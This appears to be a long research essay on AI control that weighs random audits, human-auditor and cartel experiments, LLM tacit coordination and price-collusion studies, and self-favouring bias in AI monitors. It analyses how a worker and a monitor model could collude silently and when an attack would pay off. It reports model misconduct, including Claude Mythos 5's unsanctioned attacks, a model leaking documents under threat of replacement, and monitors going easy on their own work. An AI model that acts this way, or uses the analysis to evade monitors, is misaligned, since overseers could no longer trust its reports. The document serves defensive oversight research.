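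Internal measurements can reveal more than a model's written reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because testers can't correct a collusion rate for test awareness without knowing whether awareness raised or lowered it.

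These doubts weaken a clean result more than a bad one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

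### Random audits in deployment

Auditing real work avoids the problem of making a test look real. The blue team lets the worker and monitor finish, then audits a random sample of the outputs, including ones that the monitor passed. The models have no test to recognise, as long as neither can predict which outputs the team will pick.

Random selection also solves much of the independence problem. Even if all the harmful outputs come from one project in one week, each is as likely to be sampled as any other output. The rule of three therefore holds for all the work the team sampled from, but not for next month's work if the tasks change.

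The cost of auditing is mostly labour. A hypothetical company that handles a million tasks a month and audits 1% of them would do 10,000 audits. At half an hour each, these would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time staff. If auditors catch 80% of the harmful outputs they examine, each harmful output has a 0.8% chance of being caught.

At a collusion rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditors would find about eight of the month's 1,000 harmful outputs, and would almost certainly find at least one. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be ten harmful outputs and only about an 8% chance of finding any. In both cases nearly all the harmful outputs get through. A developer can learn from audits on this scale that it has a problem, but they are a poor defence against a single disastrous act.

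Automatic monitoring, by contrast, can cover all of a model's work, but it relies on a monitor whose honesty may be in doubt. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside and outside the company, which it says takes significant compute. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

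Audits may also deter collusion. Game theorists study this kind of deterrence in inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on a check. Suppose a colluding pair gains G from each harmful output that gets through and loses L if an audit catches it. The pair can no longer expect to gain from collusion once the chance of being caught reaches G/(G + L). That threshold is 1% if L is 99 times G, and 50% if L equals G. The audits must be unpredictable, because otherwise the pair could wait for an output that nobody will examine.

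In theory, a blue team that weighs up each audit separately will stop auditing when harmful outputs become rare enough, which gives the colluders room to operate. If an audit costs 50 and catching a harmful output is worth 50,000, for example, the team will stop when fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is harmful. The team does better to commit to an audit rate in advance and stick to it through long periods in which the audits find nothing. Penalties, like rewards, work only on a model that cares about them, and a model that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway may have little to lose.

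### What one discovery is worth

If auditors have a 0.8% chance of discovering a harmful output, each one they find represents about 125 that occurred. The first find therefore justifies a search through past work, if the company has kept the outputs and the monitor's ratings. Clustering makes repeated tests less informative, but it helps this search, because if collusion depends on a certain kind of task, investigators know where to look. Since every copy of a model has the same training, what they learn from one case may apply wherever the company uses that model.

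Investigating one incident can lead researchers to problems in other models, as happened with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi and colleagues then rebuilt the situation in simulation, varied it, and found similar problems in models from other developers. None of this involved collusion, but an audit that exposed a colluding monitor could prompt the same kind of search.

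OpenAI also looks for failures before an accident reveals them. It gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to find ways to make a model misbehave, and lets them change the tasks and try again. This can find failures too rare to show up in a random sample, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary work. When the agents expose a gap in OpenAI's tests, the company confirms the finding and turns it into a fixed test that it can run on later models, though fixed tests can also make monitors look better than they are.

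Auditors need to confirm apparent sabotage because false alarms can easily outnumber rare real cases. If they mistake 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs for sabotage, 10,000 audits will produce about ten false alarms, more than the eight real cases in the example. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Except in tests designed to trigger it, every alarm at that level had been false.

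## Experiments with human auditors and cartels

Random audits deter people only if the auditors are honest, and economists have tested several ways to keep them honest. The best-known test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured what the plant released into air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Among other safeguards, the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for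 more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before, and the rest got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
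- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

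The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system. For particulate matter (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit. They had placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where an invented reading would pass without looking unusual. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

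Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

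About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL, the four researchers' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

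The dirtiest plants accounted for the whole reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

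The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. Without checks, auditors could pocket the higher pay or pass it back to the plant. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would win auditors business.

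Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the bonus began everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

In a parallel test, the researchers had the regulator inspect some plants more often. According to a summary of the project's results on Grantome, a database of research grants, this improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

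Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither plants nor officials can choose. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from mayors

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who picks the auditor. Until 2011, municipalities chose the auditors who reviewed their budgets. A new law required auditors to be drawn at random instead, starting in each municipality when its current auditor's three-year term ended. Because those terms ended at different times, researchers could compare municipalities that had switched with others that had not.

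*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the share of auditors serving a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share living in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

However, the reform brought in thousands of new auditors, broke local ties and removed the hope of reappointment at the same time, and Vannutelli found signs that all three mattered. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came where the draw produced a newcomer. Large municipalities could only draw experienced auditors but improved too, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The gains were concentrated where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so still had a reason to please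 the mayor.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported budget surpluses fell and signs of financial distress increased, which they attribute to more honest accounts. They tested this explanation with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in unmanipulated numbers. They found no effect on signs of manipulation in Italy as a whole, but a reduction in the centre and south.

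The two studies report opposite changes in surpluses, and their methods may explain part of the difference. Barone and colleagues' comparison group included some regions that the reform had not yet reached, whereas Vannutelli excluded these regions because they set their own fiscal rules. A better auditor could also lower the reported surplus by exposing a deficit that the old auditor had hidden, or raise it by getting the mayor to fix the deficit. Similarly, if alarms increased after developers replaced a monitor, the new monitor might be more honest or more prone to false alarms, or the worker might have got worse. The developers would have to audit some of the outputs to find out.

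### Rotating the people who could be bribed

Rotation is a milder remedy, since it only stops the same two people from dealing with each other for long. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink paired people who could offer bribes with people playing public officials. Bribes and the harmful decisions they bought fell significantly when the pairs changed at random every round instead of staying fixed.

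Later experiments suggest that staff rotation works mainly because strangers can't rely on each other. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials were less likely to return the favour after taking a bribe from a stranger. German participants playing firms seem to have expected this, and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed themselves to returning any favour. Rotation then had no effect on how many firms offered bribes, though officials accepted fewer of them.

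*Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a control setup. A firm reported its own emissions, a verifier reviewed the report and an official could make a spot check. These roles roughly match the worker, the monitor and the auditor. The firm and the verifier could chat and agree on a bribe. When the experimenters rotated everyone, firms and verifiers became significantly more honest. Rotating only the verifier or only the official did not significantly improve reporting. No form of rotation significantly changed the officials' behaviour. The partial rotations had fewer participants than the full one, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect from them.

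There is little evidence on staff rotation from real workplaces. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of rotation in customs services by the anti-corruption research centre U4, found that support for rotation came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments.

### Fines, leniency and rewards for cartel members

Another approach turns colluders against each other. Many competition authorities offer leniency to a cartel member who reports the cartel, and a few also pay rewards. The effects are hard to measure in real markets because nobody can count undetected cartels.

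Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, created cartels in the laboratory with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Each participant played a firm with one rival and chose a price from 0 to 12 every round. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one charged 9 and the other undercut it by charging 7, the undercutter earned 296 and the rival earned 20. After each round, there was a 15% chance that everyone would get a new rival.

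Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. In the three versions with law enforcement, an undiscovered cartel had a 10% chance of detection each round, and each member lost 200 points if it was detected. The average loss of 20 points per round was well below the 80 extra points that each member earned from a successful cartel. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw the other's price or openly afterwards.

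With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a player who was the only one to report paid nothing, and under the reward scheme that player also received the partner's 200-point fine. A player who undercut a partner charging 9 and reported secretly could therefore make 496 points in one round, compared with 180 for keeping the agreement.

| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
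|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel, average per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a member reports the cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Cartel members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines reduced the number of cartels but slightly raised the average price, because the surviving cartels charged more. The ability to report seems to have helped these cartels hold together. When only one player broke the agreement, the other reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though both then lost 200 points. In an extra version of the game run in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, and cartel prices fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Players had used reports to punish cheats even when they would never meet the same partner again, so anger or a sense of fairness probably played a part.

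Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone, and a cartel that one member had betrayed almost never formed again. But average prices were about the same as with no enforcement. Players seem to have realised that a betrayal would lead to a long price war, and this kept the remaining cartels stable.

Only rewards brought the average price clearly below the level without enforcement, though it stayed above the competitive price of 3. Players formed 120 cartels under this scheme and reported 118 of them in the first round. They had usually formed the cartel to trick their partner and collect the reward, whereas in Felli and Hortala-Vallve's theory the reward deters every side deal and the principal never has to pay it.

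Pairs could also have exploited the scheme by taking turns reporting each other, since one player's fine paid for the other's reward. No pair did, perhaps because the game let them discuss only prices. Keeping the reward well below the fine would close this loophole.

The results depend on the details of the game. Bigoni and colleagues compare theirs with two earlier experiments. In Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten's experiment, rewards deterred cartels no better than leniency did. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's, leniency lowered prices but didn't stop cartels from re-forming. Players in that experiment could report only after prices became public, so they couldn't betray a partner and report in the same move. An earlier version of the Stockholm and Rome study, by Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), also found differences between the two cities and suggested that culture may affect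 which policy works best.

### Which defences carry over to AI monitors

The repeat checks most closely resemble a blue team's random audits, which are informative even if the monitor doesn't care about being caught. But the auditors in Gujarat were easy to expose because they lied routinely. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each, and each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 96% chance that at least one false reading was rechecked. If a monitor covers for the worker only once, that chance is 20%. The colleges could also measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas no instrument measures whether a program contains a hidden flaw.

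Who chooses the monitor also matters for AI systems. A worker in a control experiment can't choose its own monitor, but an agent that is free to delegate tasks might be able to choose which other agent reviews its work. People can also recreate the old Gujarat system if the team that wants the worker's output picks the monitor, because that team may choose the one that raises the fewest alarms. A developer can avoid this by giving the choice to somebody with no stake in the output. The same concern applies to outside assessors whom an AI company selects itself.

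Rotation among copies of one model probably achieves little. Rotation works on people by replacing a familiar partner with a stranger, but a second copy has the same training and aims as the first. Many models also start each task without memory of earlier ones, so there may be no relationship to break. Drawing the monitor at random from several different models makes more sense, because the worker can't be sure which one will read its output. Even this may not be enough, since changing only the verifier did not help in the three-player experiment.

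A developer can partly reproduce pay for accuracy in training by rewarding a monitor for ratings that match audit results. Unlike an AI monitor, though, the auditors in Gujarat also had a certificate and future fees to lose.

Leniency and rewards depend most heavily on human motives. They worked in the laboratory because each player wanted points for themselves and would take them from the other. Two models with different goals might behave similarly, and a reward could then make each wary of trusting the other. Two copies of a model that want the same outcome have no such rivalry. If they valued the reward, they could stage harmless collusion and report it to collect the reward.

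## Experiments on models coordinating without communication

Two copies of a model, one acting as worker and the other as monitor, may have the same goal and still fail to achieve it. If the worker submits a harmful program and the monitor reports it, the attack fails and the developer learns that the worker is dangerous. Copies that can't exchange messages have to arrive at the same plan separately. Researchers have used simple games to test whether models can do this.

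### Focal points

Suppose two people who can't communicate each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. Standard game theory doesn't determine which number they should choose, because every number is a good choice if the other person picks it too. In practice people do much better than chance, because many choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied such games in 1960, called such a choice a focal point.

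A focal point works only if both players find the same thing obvious. Two copies of one model have an advantage here because what stands out to one probably stands out to the other.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people. Its questions came from an earlier experiment with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, which used 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the instructions, players picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers put each question to each model 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders.

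The coordination index measures success as the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. If n players answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1).

Suppose seven of ten players choose one option and three choose another. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw two players in order. Both chose the first option in 7 × 6 = 42 of these and the second in 3 × 2 = 6, so the index is 48/90, or 0.53. Aharon and colleagues then multiply the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 on average. With five options, the highest possible score is 5, and these ten players would score 2.67.

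| | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched each other's answers barely more often than chance until they had a reason to match, and then they matched much more often. The models improved much less, because they already gave similar answers before anyone asked them to.

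The table compares models only with others in their own family. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Belonging to the same family therefore helps models coordinate, and it can also give them the same blind spots.

The models did worst where people relied on culture. On one question, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night and their score rose to 4.74. On another, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models tended to take whichever option came first, which works poorly when the order changes between runs.

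More reasoning didn't help models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option. When given a list of years and told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, instead of 2000.

These failures are only mildly reassuring, because a worker and a monitor need to match each other, and they can do that without understanding what people find obvious.

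### Shared habits and deliberate matching

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished between models giving the same answer by habit and doing so on purpose. They asked 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for matching a partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

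| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Most of the copies' success came from their tendency to give the same answers by default, since they matched 58% of the time even without a reward for matching. But the models could also change their answers when matching was rewarded. When they could name any positive number, they chose 1 in 5.8% of answers without a reward and 78.8% with one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

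If the monitor came from another developer, the two models would find it harder to match each other's answers, but they would still match far more often than humans do. Models from different companies can give very similar answers. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty developers named a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

Copies of a model are bad at choosing differently from each other, but this probably gives a blue team little protection. People assign the worker and the monitor their different jobs, so the models don't have to work out who does what.

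### When a failed match is costly

Players in a naming game lose nothing if they fail to match, but a worker may lose a lot if its monitor reports it. Game theorists study a similar risk in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and a hunter who goes alone gets nothing. Either can hunt a hare instead, which is worth less but needs no partner.

For a worker that wants to cause harm, behaving well is the safe option, like hunting hare in a stag hunt. As with random audits, whether it attacks depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If it would lose three times as much from being reported as it would gain from success, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the monitor will cover for it is above 75%. Doubt about the monitor can therefore deter a worker even if the monitor would have covered for it.

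In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four different families never cooperated in a stag hunt when they couldn't send messages, while models from the same family cooperated 52.2% of the time. That would fall well short of the 75% in the example, though a rate from one game can't be applied directly to another.

Newer models coordinate better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves and told them that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 meant the result expected from players who couldn't coordinate, and 1 meant the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the stag hunt and a game that rewarded players for making different choices. Several smaller models scored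 below −0.5 in that last game.

The smaller models coordinated much worse in teams, and with three actions to choose from, most of them scored below 0 in nearly every game. This hints that adding monitors could make silent coordination harder, but Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost.

Repetition helps models coordinate, though. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. Five models matched in all of the first twenty meetings by taking the first name. When each agent saw the list in its own order, all five still settled on a common name, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings to do so.

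### How repeated play keeps prices high

Rival sellers that compete repeatedly can also coordinate without an agreement. A seller that undercuts its rival today can expect the rival to cut its price tomorrow, and this threat can keep prices high.

In Bigoni and colleagues' laboratory game, a firm earned 180 points a round when both charged the high price, 100 when both charged the competitive one and 296 when it undercut a high-priced rival. Suppose each firm charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the competitive price from then on. Undercutting gains 116 points once and loses 80 in every later round. If a firm values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses are worth 80 × d/(1 − d) today. They outweigh the gain when d is above about 0.59, so only sufficiently patient firms keep the price high.

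The same theory also allows both firms to charge the competitive price throughout, and it allows many outcomes in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory shows which prices can last but doesn't predict which ones a particular pair of sellers will reach. Experiments are needed to find that out.

### Language models that set prices

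*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or of who the rival was.

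Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions the researchers tried. The version that stressed profit brought the firms close to monopoly profits, while the one that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting led to lower prices. A later revision of the paper reports that the results hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

The agents seem to have priced high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with a smaller cut of their own, which looks like mild punishment.

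Later experiments tested how easily this collusion breaks down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two AI sellers instructed to value future profits raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one seller cared only about the present, and to 7% when one had less data about the other. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also studied markets with three sellers, and all three proprietary models they tested kept prices above the competitive level.

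Mixing models from different developers is a less reliable remedy than it sounds. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put the cheapest models from four developers into markets with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column of the table gives the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
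|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The degree of collusion depended on which models were mixed. The GPT sellers did badly because they charged too much and lost customers, not because they competed.

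Lee's data also cast doubt on how much strategy lies behind the high prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. Sellers colluding skilfully would have lowered their prices quickly.

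A high price can thus result from agents starting at the same price and tending to stay there. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, abandoned a pricing trial because new agents didn't start out pricing competitively, so the trial couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from inertia. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a better design, in which agents start near the competitive price and the researchers watch whether they move away from it.

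Coordination also depends on what the agents see. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that set a price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high. When agents saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

### What the games leave out

Neither kind of game tests whether a monitor will cover for a worker. The naming games reward models for matching, and the pricing agents are following instructions to earn money for their owners. A colluding monitor would have to work against the people who gave it the job. A model might be very good at coordinating but never use that ability against its developers. Pricing agents can also watch each other for hundreds of rounds, while a monitor may see a worker's output once and keep no memory of it.

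Cahyono's main experiment comes closer, although its agents could exchange short messages. Two agents each checked a program, then accepted or rejected the other's verdict. The rules required each agent to read the other's complete log before accepting, but the log never fitted into the messages. Accepting usually earned a reward, and the pairs learned to accept. After learning that the rewards had stopped, pairs from three different models still broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds.

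Sharing a model was not enough to make the agents collude. Once the rewards stopped, a new copy that replaced one of the agents never accepted unverified work, and erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. But while the rewards continued, replacing one agent often failed to end the collusion, because the replacement also learned to accept unverified work.

The collusion the agents had learned was also milder than covering for sabotage. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

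## Experiments on models judging their own or similar work

A monitor can also approve bad work without intending to help the worker, because it is lenient or shares the worker's blind spot. These failures are much easier to study than collusion because researchers don't need a malicious model.

### The same action in a fresh context and in the model's own turn

Programming agents often review their own code. The simplest way to arrange this is to let the agent write a patch (a set of changes to a program) and then ask, in the same conversation, whether the patch is any good. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects the answer. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions in three formats:

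- In a fresh context, the user shows the model an action in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and the rating in a single reply.

The researchers compared ratings of the same action across formats, so a preference for a certain style of code can't explain a difference in the ratings. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

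The experiments used four main datasets. The first consisted of patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined whether each patch was correct. For the second, the researchers planted requests for something insecure in code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers, and kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. The third contained 200 ready-made situations in which an agent operates a computer, many of them involving phishing emails. The fourth was an office simulation in which a model under threat of replacement could leak confidential documents by email.

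The effect on code correctness was measured with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

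That loss can matter a lot to a blue team. Suppose the ratings of correct and incorrect patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the team sets its threshold so that 5% of correct patches raise an alarm. The monitor then catches about 95% of incorrect patches at an AUROC of 0.99, but only 63% at 0.92 and 54% at 0.89.

The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. All ten models showed it in at least one setting, though not in every setting.

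Telling a model that it wrote the code does not by itself cause the bias. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted by large amounts only when the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

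Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no preference for work they knew to be their own. If the models learned who wrote the work from a label, the test may have missed a bias that would appear when a model reviews its own earlier message.

The obvious defence is to copy the action, and whatever the monitor needs to understand it, into a new conversation. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the system can't reuse its computation from the old conversation, but it probably takes the least of any defence in this area.

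A fresh context can also help distinguish the bias from collusion. A copy colluding with the worker could protect it in a new conversation too, as long as it recognised the worker's code. GPT-5's ratings were almost perfectly accurate in a fresh context, which suggests that it was not protecting its patches. Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion can occur without deliberate scheming, so finding one is not decisive evidence of scheming.

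The experiments used short tasks, and models rarely take extremely harmful actions of their own accord, so nobody knows how large the bias would be in a long real task that went badly wrong.

### Why fixed tests flatter monitors

Developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of good and bad examples written by people or other models, so that they can reuse the collection and compare monitors on the same material. But the collection may contain nothing the monitor itself produced, and self-attribution bias is strongest on a model's own work.

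Khullar and colleagues showed that testing a monitor on another model's work can mislead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 patches written by GPT-5, in formats that presented them as Claude's own, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. When a model reviewed its own patches in those formats, its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. A developer who relied on the test with GPT-5's patches would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context.

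The damage is hard to notice afterwards because the bias mainly raised the ratings of incorrect patches and had less effect on those of correct ones. If a blue team sets its threshold on the fixed test, more incorrect patches will get through in real use than the team expected, but correct patches will raise about as many false alarms as expected, or slightly fewer. The colluding monitor in the worked example likewise reduces safety while usefulness looks normal.

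Fixed tests can sometimes reveal the bias. In the ready-made computer situations, ratings shifted even though the model had not taken the actions. Still, a blue team should test its monitor on fresh output from the actual worker, in the exact format used in deployment. It should also repeat the test when either model changes, since examples from an older worker may not contain the new one's faults.

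### Judges that favour themselves and their relatives

A fresh context removes the cue from the conversation, but the model may still be lenient with the work itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by having twelve models write programs and then judge whether each program would pass each test. Running the programs gave the objectively correct answers.

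The researchers counted how often a judge wrongly marked a program's failed tests as passed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passed 6% of its own failures and 3% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio would be 2.

| Judge | Verdicts that were correct | Leniency ratio for its own programs |
|---|---|---|
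| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also by far the most biased. Both can be true because a judge that makes few mistakes can still make most of them on its own work. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a blue team that uses a copy of the worker as its monitor.

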